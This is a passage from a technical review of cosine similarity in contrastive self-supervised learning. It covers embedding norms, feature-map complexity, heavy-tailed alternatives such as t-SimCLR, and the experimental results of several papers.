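Cut-initialisation is a more direct test. It divides all the network's starting weights by a constant, so the embeddings start out short. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it raised SimSiam's accuracy after 100 epochs from 33.6% to 52.9% and BYOL's from 26.0% to 54.2%. It also helped two versions of MoCo. With DINO, whose loss doesn't use cosine similarity, it lowered accuracy from 43.7% to 29.0%. This supports the explanation, because if smaller starting weights helped networks in general, they should have helped DINO too.

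Much of the benefit of cut-initialisation is faster training. After 500 epochs, BYOL scored 68.6% with it and 67.7% without, although SimSiam still gained about five points. The benefit also depends on settings such as batch size. In a later SimSiam test, cut-initialisation lowered accuracy after 100 epochs from 46.1% to 43.1% with a batch size of 256, but raised it from 32.6% to 44.3% with a batch size of 1,024.

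Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) ran the later test in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*. They also tried multiplying each embedding's gradient by the embedding's length, which cancels the division by ‖z‖. With SimCLR, this raised accuracy after 500 epochs from 51.9% to 54.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 85.2% to 86.5% on CIFAR-10. But it required a different learning-rate schedule, and training failed on ImageNet-100 and with methods that use no negatives.

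Embedding length can therefore explain why a network learns slowly, and if training stops too early, the network's features may be poor. These tests don't show how length affects transfer, because they measured accuracy on the same datasets used for training.

### Length as a measure of confidence

If each update lengthens an embedding, the kinds of input the network sees most often should end up with the longest embeddings. Draganov and colleagues checked this in a simulation with four classes, where the first class supplied about half of the examples, the second about a quarter, and so on. The embeddings of the common classes grew longer than those of the rare ones. Even when the classes were equally common, embeddings in crowded regions of the sphere tended to be longer than isolated ones.

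The same pattern appeared with photographs. SimCLR and SimSiam networks trained on CIFAR-10 produced slightly shorter embeddings for new CIFAR-10 images and much shorter ones for CIFAR-100 images, which show different classes. Swapping the two datasets gave the same result. Images with longer embeddings were also easier to classify. In a dataset where about 50 people had labelled each image, people agreed more on the labels of images with longer embeddings.

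An embedding's length can therefore help to identify unfamiliar inputs, but cosine similarity ignores it. Cosine similarity also makes training uneven, because familiar images have longer embeddings and so receive smaller gradients. This may be why cut-initialisation helped most when some classes were rare. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, it raised SimSiam's accuracy from 47.0% to 61.7%.

A loss based on Euclidean distance can use embedding length to separate the classes. *Unsupervised visualization of image datasets using contrastive learning* (Böhm, Berens and Kobak, 2022) reports that embedding lengths differed strongly between CIFAR-10 classes after training with such a loss, but showed no clear pattern by class after training with cosine similarity. This doesn't contradict the link between length and confidence, because length can vary among the images within each class.

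### SimCLR as neighbour embedding

The argument about the complexity of the feature map starts from an older method for drawing data, stochastic neighbour embedding (SNE). SNE places a point on a map for each input and tries to keep close inputs close together. For each input i, it turns the distances to all the other inputs into shares that add up to one:

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

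The constant σᵢ sets how quickly the share falls with distance. SNE computes similar shares Q from the distances between points on the map, then moves the points to minimise

$$\sum_i\sum_j P_{j|i}\log\frac{P_{j|i}}{Q_{j|i}}$$

This sum is zero when the two sets of shares match.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Your Contrastive Learning Is Secretly Doing Stochastic Neighbor Embedding*, point out that SimCLR minimises the same expression with a different P. For each view, P is 1 for its positive partner and 0 for every other view, so the only term left is −log Q for the partner. If Q is the softmax share computed from cosine similarities, this is the InfoNCE loss.

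The Q used in SimCLR also has the same form as SNE's. For two vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 − 2s, so

$$e^{s/\tau} = e^{1/\tau}\exp\left(-\frac{\|\hat z-\hat w\|^2}{2\tau}\right)$$

Böhm and colleagues note that this is SNE's Gaussian function of distance multiplied by a constant, which cancels in the softmax. For example, a similarity of 0.9 corresponds to a squared distance of 0.2, so at a temperature of 0.5 both sides of the equation equal about 6.05.

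SNE and SimCLR differ most importantly in how they decide which inputs are similar. In SNE, a photograph of a dog might have a larger P with a photograph of a cat than with one of an aeroplane. In SimCLR, both pairs are negatives, so P is 0 for both, and the loss contains no target for how far apart different images should be. Some augmentations do make P depend on the distance between inputs. Gaussian noise, for example, is more likely to turn an input into a nearby input than a distant one.

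### How the sphere rearranges clusters

Suppose the data form a few tight clusters and the network gives every point in a cluster the same embedding. The network can then lower the loss only by moving the clusters' embeddings apart. On a circle, the best arrangement places them at the vertices of a regular polygon, regardless of the distances between the clusters in the input.

Hu and colleagues argue that this spherical constraint pulls distant clusters together and pushes nearby ones apart. Pushing nearby clusters apart may make them easier to classify when the test data resemble the training data. But the network must also change its output sharply over some small distances and barely change it over some large ones. They write that the constraint "adds to the complexity of the feature mapping", which could make the features less robust to changes in the data.

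They measure complexity by the average ratio of feature distance to input distance over random pairs of inputs:

$$C(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\frac{\|f(x)-f(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

They call this the expected Lipschitz constant. An ordinary Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on this ratio, so it depends on the steepest part of the map. C(f) is an average, so a map can have a low C(f) and still be very steep in a few places.

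One of their examples has four clusters on a line, A to D, with means of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The embeddings lie on a circle of radius 1, so the best arrangement is a square with sides of √2, or about 1.41, and diagonals of 2. Changing which cluster goes to which corner can change C(f) but not the loss.

If we treat each cluster as a single point, there are six pairs. In the natural order, A–B–C–D, the pairs A–B, B–C and C–D are 1 unit apart in the input and lie along sides of the square, so each has a ratio of 1.41. A and D also share a side but are 3 units apart, so their ratio is 0.47. The pairs A–C and B–D are 2 units apart and lie on diagonals, so each has a ratio of 1. The six ratios average 1.12.

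If we ignore rotations and reflections, the square has only two other orders. The last column of the table shows the effect of moving the mean of D from 4 to 100.

| Order around the square | Opposite corners | C(f), means 1, 2, 3, 4 | C(f), means 1, 2, 3, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B–C–D | A and C, B and D | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| A–B–D–C | A and D, B and C | 1.15 | 0.70 |
| A–C–B–D | A and B, C and D | 1.22 | 0.70 |

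The natural order has the lowest C(f) in both cases. But moving D does not change the square. A and D are now 99 units apart in the input but still only 1.41 apart in the embedding, the same as A and B. An algorithm that used only these embeddings could not detect that D is an outlier.

The problem looks simpler on a circle than it does in higher dimensions. With three-dimensional embeddings, the four clusters could form a regular tetrahedron, in which every pair is equally far apart. C(f) would then be 1.18 for the original means, whatever the order, and the embeddings would contain no information about which clusters were neighbours. SimCLR's embeddings usually have 128 dimensions, which is enough to place ten classes at equal distances from one another. However, Hu and colleagues found that SimCLR's features for CIFAR-10 animals were more similar to each other than to its features for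 vehicles, so real networks don't reach this perfectly even arrangement.

### Does training favour a low C(f)?

In the four-cluster example, SimCLR consistently placed the clusters in their natural order, whatever the starting weights. The loss can't explain this, because all three orders have the same loss. Hu and colleagues hypothesise that training tends to find the solution with the lowest C(f).

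They prove that if the positions on the sphere are fixed, the assignment of inputs to positions with the lowest C(f) also best preserves neighbours, in the sense that it minimises the sum of squared differences between input similarity and embedding similarity. They define the similarity of two inputs as one divided by their distance, and the similarity of two embeddings as minus their distance. When the square is expanded, the only term that depends on the assignment is proportional to C(f). This explains why a low C(f) goes with a sensible order, but it doesn't show that gradient descent tends towards a low C(f).

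The evidence from training is mixed. With a small network and clustered data, C(f) started low, rose for about 100 steps and then fell steadily. The SNE loss, which measures how well the embedding preserves neighbours, dropped during those first 100 steps and then stayed flat. The network therefore seems to have found a good order while C(f) was still rising.

The later fall in C(f) could have a simpler cause. Some random pairs come from the same cluster, so their inputs are very close together. If two such inputs are 0.1 apart and their embeddings are 0.2 apart, the ratio is 2, and it falls towards zero as training brings the embeddings together. The contrastive loss directly encourages this, so C(f) could fall even if training had no separate preference for a simple map.

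On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues found that C(f) rose and then fell in the output of the projection head, but fell throughout training in the representation, which downstream tasks use. C(f) at the projection head followed almost exactly the same curve as the length of the representation. In the small network, C(f) closely followed the sum of squared weights. These experiments don't show whether training favours a low C(f) or something else that changes along with it.

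In *Dynamics Over Landscape*, Calder and Lee (2026) offer a different explanation for how training finds useful arrangements. They show that once an encoder gives every augmentation of an input the same embedding, the SimCLR loss no longer depends on how the inputs are distributed. The loss also has infinitely many poor local minima. Calder and Lee therefore study how an update for one input changes the features of others. The clusters become linearly separable if updates affect inputs in the same cluster much more than inputs in other clusters, and if the augmentations connect the data in the right way.

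In tests on synthetic shapes, photographs, text and solutions to differential equations, the measure of this effect rose sharply before the clusters separated. Calder and Lee haven't proved that training always reaches the necessary level. But their account doesn't depend on a preference for a low C(f), and they agree with Hu and colleagues that the loss alone can't explain which arrangement a network learns.

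### The five-cluster shift test

Hu and colleagues tested the claim about robustness with 250 points in five clusters on a plane. Each positive pair was two random points from the same cluster. With cosine similarity, the embeddings of the clusters formed a pentagon. When the researchers replaced cosine similarity with negative Euclidean distance and stopped scaling the embeddings to length one, a cluster far from the others in the input also stayed far from them in the embedding.

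After all the data was shifted by 1 unit along both axes, a linear classifier reached 48.4% accuracy with the cosine network but 100% with the Euclidean network. The shift kept the distances between the points the same, so the cosine network's low accuracy came from how it handled unfamiliar positions.

Complexity may not be the cause of this difference. In an invented example, the network copies its two-dimensional input, and four clusters lie at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Scaling to length one changes nothing, because the points are already on the circle and their directions are 90° apart. If every cluster moves by 3 units along both axes, their directions become about 37°, 53°, 56° and 34°, so a little noise is enough to mix some of them up after scaling. Without scaling, the four clusters would still form the same square.

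On the original points, C(f) is 1 with or without scaling. On the shifted points, it is still 1 without scaling but falls to 0.15 with it. The scaled features become hard to separate because the map is too flat in the new region, so a lower C(f) goes with worse features. Scaling causes the problem in this example by removing length, which would have kept the clusters apart.

The experiment by Hu and colleagues used one synthetic dataset and one kind of shift, and it changed the similarity function and the use of scaling together. In their larger comparisons, the Euclidean methods t-SimCLR and t-MoCo-v2 did better on several OOD tasks, but those comparisons don't separate complexity from the other effects of changing the similarity function. A better test of the complexity argument would keep cosine similarity, train networks with different values of C(f), and check whether the simpler ones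 performed better on shifted data.

### Comparing complexity between the sphere and Euclidean space

A more basic problem with using C(f) to compare the two kinds of embedding is that it depends on their scale. Multiplying every feature by 10 multiplies C(f) by 10, even though a linear classifier can separate the classes just as well. Euclidean embeddings can have any scale, unlike embeddings on the unit sphere. Hu and colleagues report that C(f) was much lower for t-SimCLR than for SimCLR on CIFAR-10, but t-SimCLR's features were also much shorter, which could explain some or all of the difference.

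The four-cluster example shows the same problem. A map that copies the input preserves every distance and has a C(f) of 1. With D at 100, the square has a C(f) of 0.65, so by this measure it is simpler than a perfect copy. C(f) fell when D moved away, even though the square then represented the data much less accurately.

The ratio of the greatest stretch to the smallest matches the argument better because it doesn't depend on scale. It is 1 for a perfect copy at any size. For the square in its natural order, the ratio is 1.41/0.47, or 3, with the original means, and it rises to 99 when D moves to 100. This supports the claim that the sphere distorts distances between clusters, but it doesn't show that the distortion harms a downstream task.

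Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2024) handle the scale problem differently in *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*. Their measure, geometric complexity, is the average squared size of the features' derivatives with respect to the input. Multiplying the features by 10 raises it by a factor of 100, but their theorem divides it by the squared distances between class centres, which rise by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. They prove that, under a mild condition on the data, this ratio limits how widely features spread within classes relative to the distances between classes.

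They also found that lower geometric complexity was associated with better transfer. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on labelled images from some of the classes in CIFAR-FS, a version of CIFAR-100 for testing how well models learn from few labels, and tested it on new classes with five labelled images each. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger weight penalties lowered the complexity and raised accuracy on the new classes.

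This is some evidence that smoother feature maps transfer better, but those training settings can affect accuracy in other ways. The networks learned from labels, and the new classes came from the same dataset, so the study provides little evidence about whether cosine similarity makes self-supervised features less robust to a shift in the data.

### Simple features and a complex map

The claim that cosine similarity makes the feature map more complex is compatible with the evidence that contrastive networks tend to learn simple features. Complexity here means how sharply the features change with the input, whereas simple features are ones that are easy to learn.

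Suppose an encoder ignores shape and records only colour, and the images come in three similar shades of red and one shade of blue. If the encoder spreads the four shades evenly around a circle, two of the reds will be as far apart as a red and the blue. The map is then steep between the reds, even though colour is an easy feature.

A preference for a low C(f) could cause a network to choose easy features. For example, suppose the background and the object in a set of images vary independently. Changing the background moves an image 6 units in pixel space, while changing the object moves it 1 unit. The embedding is a single number scaled to length one, so it can only be +1 or −1. One encoder uses this number to represent the background, and another uses it to represent the object. If augmentation changes neither property, both encoders have the same contrastive loss.

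Over the six pairs of possible images, the complexity C(f) is 0.22 for the background encoder and 0.78 for the object encoder. Separating two objects requires a large change in the embedding over a small distance in pixels, while separating two backgrounds allows a more gradual change. If training favours a low C(f), the encoder will learn the background and suppress the object. The sphere determines which positions the embeddings must take, and the preference for a smooth map helps determine whether images are assigned to those positions by background or by object.

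Augmentation can divide the data into more clusters than a network with limited capacity can separate. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) proves that, in a theoretical model of this case, contrastive learning finds the groups that the network can represent and ignores finer divisions within them. The theory also covers networks with a limit on how sharply their output can change. These networks cannot give very different features to clusters that are too close together in the input.

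In their model, ignoring some clusters can be useful because it lets a small representation serve tasks that depend on the larger groups. But the features would lack the information needed for a task that depends on one of the finer divisions. In their test on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 could represent only a small number of clusters. Their loss uses squared distances and keeps the features varied and uncorrelated, without scaling to length one, so a preference for some features over others can arise without cosine similarity.

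## Tests of other similarity functions

If scaling embeddings to length one harms transfer, a network trained with a different similarity function should transfer better. Hu and colleagues found that such a network did transfer better, but in other experiments, networks trained without the scaling learned almost nothing. Much of this disagreement seems to come from differences in the temperature and other settings each study used.

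### The t-SimCLR loss

Hu and colleagues took their replacement from t-SNE, a later version of SNE that measures similarity on the map with Student's t-distribution instead of a Gaussian. For two embeddings a distance d apart, their similarity is

$$q(d) = \left(1+\frac{d^2}{\tau\nu}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2}$$

where τ is a temperature and ν, the degrees of freedom, sets how quickly the function falls. In a batch of n images with two views each, the t-SimCLR loss is

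$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log\frac{q(d_{i,i'})}{\sum_{j\neq k}q(d_{j,k})}$$

Here d_{i,i'} is the distance between the two views of image i, and the sum in the denominator covers every pair of views in the batch. The embeddings are not normalized to unit length.

The function q has a heavy tail, meaning it falls much more slowly than a Gaussian at large distances. The table uses the recommended settings, ν = 5 and τ = 5, and a Gaussian that matches q at short distances.

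| Distance | t-distribution | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.000006 |

A pair has a similarity of 0.008 when its embeddings are 10 units apart under the t-distribution, but only 6.3 units apart under the Gaussian. The t-distribution's heavy tail therefore pushes moderately different pairs far apart. This helps with the crowding problem, a term introduced with t-SNE. A space with few dimensions has too little room to keep many points at moderate distances from one another, so clusters run together.

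On CIFAR-10, t-SimCLR reached 83.9% nearest-neighbour accuracy after 200 epochs with 128-dimensional embeddings, compared with 80.8% for SimCLR. With eight dimensions, t-SimCLR scored 81.7%. After 1,000 epochs the lead had halved, to 88.8% against 87.2%. The gap was largest with two-dimensional embeddings, where t-SimCLR scored 56.6% and SimCLR 24.8%. But SimCLR scales embeddings to length one, which puts two-dimensional embeddings on a circle, so it had only one free dimension in that test.

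Hu and colleagues also tested encoders trained on CIFAR-10 on CIFAR-100. t-SimCLR was about 10 points more accurate than SimCLR with a nearest-neighbour classifier, but less than 2 points more accurate with a linear probe (48.14% against 46.4%). Most of its advantage therefore came from how it arranged its features, since a linear classifier was almost as accurate on SimCLR's.

### Transfer from ImageNet

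In a larger test, Hu and colleagues made the same change to MoCo v2 and pretrained both versions on ImageNet for 200 epochs. Under a linear probe on ImageNet, t-MoCo-v2 scored 67.0% and MoCo v2 scored 67.5%. They then fine-tuned both networks, and a MoCo v2 network pretrained for 800 epochs, on nine other datasets.

| Dataset | MoCo v2, 200 epochs | t-MoCo-v2, 200 epochs | MoCo v2, 800 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
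| Birdsnap (bird species) | 44.53% | 53.46% | 45.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.75% | 78.32% | 71.69% |
| Caltech-101 | 83.31% | 86.81% | 83.01% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.05% | 59.30% | 55.61% |
| Pets | 86.70% | 87.95% | 89.11% |
| Cars | 85.24% | 86.17% | 86.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.81% | 96.04% | 96.42% |
| Aircraft | 82.75% | 82.78% | 83.80% |
| DTD (textures) | 71.22% | 69.20% | 71.70% |
| Average | 75.37% | 77.78% | 75.89% |

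The average gain over the 200-epoch baseline was 2.4 points, and two-thirds of it came from Birdsnap and CIFAR-100. On the other seven datasets, the average gain was about one point.

t-MoCo-v2 outperformed MoCo v2 on three domain-generalisation benchmarks, each of which contains the same classes in several styles or collections. Each test trained a linear classifier on all the domains but one and evaluated it on the one left out. t-MoCo-v2 scored 61.3% on PACS, 75.1% on VLCS and 42.1% on Office-Home, an average of 59.5%. MoCo v2, which uses cosine similarity, scored 58.5%, 70.4% and 36.6%, an average of 55.2%. Extending MoCo v2's pretraining to 800 epochs raised its Office-Home score to 41.6%, closing nearly all of the gap, but barely helped on PACS and slightly reduced accuracy on VLCS.

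These are real gains at equal ImageNet accuracy, but they can't show that cosine similarity was the problem, because t-MoCo-v2 differs from MoCo v2 in several ways:

- A heavy-tailed function replaces the exponential.
- The embeddings keep their lengths.
- The denominator adds up all pairs in the batch, whereas InfoNCE adds up only the pairs that include the view being matched. The closest pairs anywhere in the batch therefore get most of the push.
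- Batch normalisation rescales each number in the embedding across the batch.
- Hu and colleagues tried 16 combinations of τ and ν for t-MoCo-v2, but they report no such search for MoCo v2 and kept most of its published settings.

The comparison also lacks a network trained from scratch.

### An experiment in which cosine similarity wins easily

*Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (Lee, 2025) reports the opposite result. Lee pretrained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs with each of three similarity functions, then tested each encoder with a linear probe on ImageNet. Cosine similarity reached 65.98% accuracy, negative Euclidean distance 10.63%, and a dot product without scaling 0.43%. Guessing would give 0.1%.

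All three runs used the cosine baseline's settings, a temperature of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1. A temperature of 0.5 suits a similarity that ranges from −1 to 1, but the other two functions produce much larger numbers. Lee's projection head ends in batch normalisation and outputs 2,048 numbers. If these are independent and each has a variance of 1, we can calculate how much the scores of unrelated pairs vary after division by the temperature.

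| Similarity | Standard deviation of scores | Temperature giving the same spread as cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Negative distance | 2 | 23 |
| Dot product | 91 | 1,024 |

With the dot product, chance differences in score between unrelated images are so large that one candidate gets nearly all the softmax weight, regardless of what it shows. With distance, the problem appears slightly later. Unrelated embeddings are about 64 units apart, and a positive pair that is just 10 units closer gets a score advantage of 20. This multiplies its softmax weight by almost 500 million, enough to outweigh all 1,022 negatives. The loss and its gradient then almost vanish while the features are still poor.

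This result is calculated for an idealised network, not measured. It fits Lee's experiment, where Lee needed a numerical safeguard to stop the loss from overflowing when the embeddings were not normalised to unit length.

The same arithmetic helps to explain why t-MoCo-v2 trained well. Hu and colleagues settled on ν = 10 and τ = 5. With these values and 128 batch-normalised numbers, the logarithm of q for unrelated pairs would have a standard deviation of about 0.6, compared with about 0.4 for cosine similarity at MoCo v2's usual temperature of 0.2. The tuned heavy-tailed loss therefore started in roughly the range where contrastive learning is known to work, while Lee's alternatives probably started far outside it.

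Both results can therefore be true. Removing the scaling but keeping the old temperature will probably produce a useless encoder, while a Euclidean similarity with its own settings can match cosine on ImageNet. Lee's ablation tested only on ImageNet, so it provides little evidence about whether cosine features transfer well.

Training settings can change accuracy even when the similarity function stays the same. In Lee's tests on CIFAR-10, SimCLR's linear-probe accuracy was 82.4% at a temperature of 1, 85.0% at 0.5 and 83.0% at 0.125. On ImageNet, changing the temperature and the balance between pulling positives together and pushing negatives apart raised accuracy from 66.0% to 67.4%, still using cosine similarity. A gain of one or two points from a new similarity function could therefore come from better tuning.

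### Losses that fix the scale in another way

A fairer comparison tunes each loss separately. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen et al.) does this for a family of losses that keep InfoNCE's alignment term but can replace uniformity on the sphere with another target distribution. Two of the alternatives use unscaled embeddings and the squared Euclidean distance between positives; one spreads the embeddings evenly through a cube, and the other gives them a normal distribution.

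To match the target distribution, the program projects the embeddings onto random directions. For each direction, it sorts the projected values and an equal number of values drawn from the target distribution, then adds up the squared differences between corresponding values. If three embeddings project to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the target values are −1, 0 and 1, the penalty is 1.21 + 0.04 + 0.49 = 1.74. Spreading the embeddings out to the target's scale lowers the penalty, which prevents them from collapsing or growing without limit.

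On CIFAR-10, linear-probe accuracy differed little between the losses, especially after more than 200 epochs. On ImageNet, some differences appeared with a two-layer projection head but disappeared with a three-layer one. The extra layer also raised accuracy with the standard loss by about one point. Scaling embeddings to length one is therefore not essential for good features, as long as something else controls their size.

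This also counts against a strong claim that cosine similarity harms the encoder. The projection head can absorb much of the difference between losses. But Chen and colleagues tested each encoder on the dataset it was pretrained on, and t-MoCo-v2 differed from MoCo v2 only when tested on datasets other than ImageNet.

### Supervised losses and class separation

*Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested how well features from supervised learning transfer. It compared networks trained on ImageNet labels with the usual softmax loss and with several alternatives. One alternative was cosine softmax, which scores each class by the cosine similarity between the image's features and a learned vector for that class. Many of the alternatives, including cosine softmax, gave higher ImageNet accuracy than the usual softmax, but linear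 classifiers on their frozen features did worse on other datasets.

Cosine similarity can't be the common cause, because losses without it had the same effect. Label smoothing, for instance, only lowers the target for the right class slightly below 100%. The alternatives all produced greater class separation, meaning that images of a class lay closer together relative to the distances between classes. As Islam and colleagues also suggested, features that group classes this tightly can lose detail that a new task needs.

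When Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, the choice of loss made little difference. The nine-dataset gain for t-MoCo-v2 is therefore unusual, since it appeared after fine-tuning. The supervised result also seems to conflict with the explanation that heavy tails help by separating clusters. But the two kinds of separation differ, because t-SimCLR pulls together only views of the same image.

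### A heavier tail on the sphere

One way to separate the shape of the similarity function from the scaling is to keep the embeddings on the sphere and change the function. Kutsuna (2023), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Heterogeneous Similarity for Distribution Shifts*, did so with t-vMF similarity:

$$\phi_\kappa = \frac{1+\cos\theta}{1+\kappa(1-\cos\theta)}-1$$

where θ is the angle between two embeddings. With κ = 0 this is ordinary cosine similarity. A positive κ makes the similarity drop faster as the angle opens, and a negative κ makes it drop more slowly. It is always 1 at 0° and −1 at 180°.

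Kutsuna used t-vMF similarity in a supervised contrastive loss, added to a loss that gives extra weight to groups with high error. The task was to recognise blond hair in the CelebA faces, where only 1,387 of about 163,000 training images show blond men. Replacing cosine with t-vMF similarity hardly changed accuracy on the worst-scoring group. The gains came from using a lower κ for negative pairs than for positive pairs.

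Using different values of κ for positives and negatives creates a margin. In the best setting for this test, κ is about 0.21 for positives and −0.15 for negatives. A negative at 90° then has a similarity of 0.18, and a positive must be within 70° to have the same similarity. The network must therefore pull positives about 20° closer than ordinary cosine similarity would require.

| Training on CelebA | Accuracy on the worst group |
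|---|---|
| Group-weighted loss alone | 50.2% |
| With contrastive loss, cosine | 65.0% |
| With contrastive loss, cosine and a fixed margin | 83.1% |
| With contrastive loss, t-vMF with two values of κ | 88.4% |

Adding a fixed margin to cosine similarity gave more than three-quarters of the improvement over cosine similarity alone. Robustness in this test depended mostly on how strongly the loss pushed the embeddings, which stayed on the unit sphere throughout.

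Results on other data were less clear. On Camelyon17, the cancer scans from several hospitals, t-vMF similarity raised accuracy at one unseen hospital from 72.4% to 80.2%, but strong weight decay without any contrastive loss reached 80.0%. On photographs from wildlife cameras, neither contrastive loss made much difference. Kutsuna did not test self-supervised training. Because t-vMF similarity goes inside InfoNCE's exponential, it also differs from the function in t-SimCLR.

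### Keeping the length of one embedding

The length (magnitude) of an embedding can carry useful information, as its link with confidence suggests. In text search, a document embedding with a large magnitude might mark a passage that answers many questions well. Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, tested whether search models could use magnitude. Their models embed queries and documents, then rank the documents by similarity to the query. Cosine similarity scales both embeddings to unit length and the dot product scales neither, so they added two versions that each scale only one.

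A document's length can change its rank. Suppose one document has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the query and length 1, and another has 0.6 and length 2. Cosine similarity ranks the first higher. If the documents keep their lengths, the scores become 0.8 and 1.2, and the order reverses. The query's length multiplies all of that query's scores equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking. During training, however, it acts like a separate temperature for each query, making the softmax sharper for some queries and softer for others.

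The table shows results for Contriever, a search model pretrained with a contrastive loss, and for the same architecture starting from random weights. Feng and Watanabe trained both on pairs of questions and relevant passages. The scores measure the quality of the top ten results on a scale from 0 to 100. TREC-DL resembles the training data, while BEIR and BRIGHT are collections from other fields.

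| Start and test | Cosine | Dot product | Only query scaled | Only document scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, TREC-DL | 57.0 | 56.5 | 57.5 | 56.3 |
| Pretrained, BEIR | 41.0 | 43.5 | 44.0 | 42.5 |
| Pretrained, BRIGHT | 7.4 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Random, TREC-DL | 38.3 | 24.6 | 21.5 | 31.7 |
| Random, BEIR | 24.4 | 13.4 | 15.5 | 21.1 |
| Random, BRIGHT | 3.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.8 |

For the pretrained model, keeping some length information made little difference on familiar data and helped on unfamiliar data, much as t-MoCo-v2 did. When training started from random weights, cosine similarity was usually much better. Self-supervised pretraining also starts from random weights, so the second half of the table is the closer comparison. It may be easier to learn what length should represent once the directions are already useful.

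Feng and Watanabe also tested a learnable version, which divides each embedding by its length raised to a power γ, where 1 gives full scaling and 0 gives none. Both powers started at 0.5 and ended between 0.499 and 0.503 in the fine-tuned models. Because the powers hardly changed, this is more a test of half-scaling than of learned scaling. They recommend the learnable version as a safe default, and it did well with Contriever. But with a larger language model and 503,000 training examples, it scored 19.3 on BEIR, while cosine scored 44.8.

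Feng and Watanabe propose that cosine similarity should work best when a task treats its two inputs as interchangeable, and that keeping the length of one vector should help when the inputs have different roles. They tested image–caption training, where the standard loss matches images to captions and captions to images. Removing the length normalization lowered the share of images whose top-ranked caption was correct from 38.4% to 25.1%. SimCLR also treats its two views alike, so by this rule, normalizing only one of them should work less well than normalizing both. The rule is less informative about t-SimCLR, because Euclidean distance is symmetric too.

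The t-distribution has also been tested outside images. In *Group Contrastive Learning for Weakly Paired Multimodal Data*, Gorla, Van Assel and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two kinds of measurement from different cells, linked only by which gene the experimenters had altered. Positive pairs were cells with the same alteration. In simulations, cosine similarity usually did better than a t-distribution kernel. In one real dataset, they left out all cells with a given alteration and predicted their gene activity from the other measurement. The t-distribution had a better average rank there when used with the best-ranked method for matching cells.

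That case resembles a distribution shift, so it gives some support to the heavy-tailed t-distribution. But each kernel did better on three of the six measures. The t-distribution had a slightly lower squared error (0.306 against 0.310), while cosine better preserved which cells were neighbours. With another matching method, cosine ranked higher. Gorla and colleagues conclude that cosine is often a good default.

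### Matching the similarity to the positive pairs

Theory suggests why no single function wins everywhere. Whiteley (2026), in *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss*, analyses what the loss rewards when there are many negatives. Let p(x′) be the distribution of the data and M(x′|x) the distribution of positives for an input x. The similarity function s defines a third distribution,

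$$Q(x'|x) \propto p(x')\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s(x,x')}{\tau}\right)$$

which is how often a softmax search for inputs like x would return x′. With k negatives, the average InfoNCE loss minus log k differs from the cross-entropy between M and Q by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/k. Cross-entropy is lowest when Q equals M, so the ideal similarity satisfies

$$\frac{s(x,x')}{\tau} = \log\frac{M(x'|x)}{p(x')} + c(x)$$

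where c(x) doesn't depend on x′. A good similarity function is one that can take this shape.

Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so exp(s/τ) can be at most e^(2/τ) times as large for one input as for another. This limit is about 55 at a temperature of 0.5 and almost 500 million at 0.1. If augmentation makes positives far more concentrated than this limit allows, no encoder can match their distribution. A high temperature therefore keeps Q close to the overall distribution of the data, which Whiteley describes as a form of regularisation.

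Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) had already shown, in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, that an encoder can recover the hidden factors that generate its inputs when the similarity function matches the distribution of positives. They assume that the generating process is invertible. If the factors are spread evenly over a sphere and positives become exponentially less likely as their cosine similarity to the original falls, an encoder that minimises InfoNCE with cosine similarity recovers the factors, apart from a rotation or reflection. If the factors instead fill a bounded region of ordinary space and positives become less likely with distance, the similarity function should use that distance.

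Cosine similarity suits hue better than position. Hues form a circle, so two-dimensional unit vectors can represent them exactly, but an object's positions along a shelf form a line. If augmentation shifts the object by normally distributed noise, the ideal similarity falls with the square of the shift. An encoder could bend the shelf into a half circle, and cosine similarity would then work well over short distances. For points 10° apart, cosine similarity falls by 1 − cos θ and the ideal similarity by θ²/2, which are both 0.015. For the two ends of the shelf, 180° apart, these drops are 2 and 4.9, so cosine similarity treats the ends as much more alike than it should.

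Hu and colleagues show that, in the ideal case for the t-distribution with ν = 1, the ratio M(x′|x)/p(x′) should be proportional to 1/(1 + d²). This ratio is zero for two clusters that augmentation never connects, so their embeddings should move apart without limit, though in practice weight decay stops them.

These results don't show which similarity function suits ordinary photographs, because nobody knows what distribution crops and colour jitter produce over an image's hidden factors. Changing the similarity function also can't make positive pairs informative about a factor that augmentation randomises completely.

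### When cosine values are arbitrary

Cosine similarity can also mislead when researchers apply it after training, as Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show for linear models in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* Suppose a recommender system predicts a user's rating by the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine similarity is 0. Multiplying the second number in every item vector by 10 and dividing the second number in every user vector by 10 leaves all the predictions the same, but the items are now (1, 10) and (1, −10), with a cosine similarity of −0.98. Using a factor of 0.1 instead of 10 gives +0.98.

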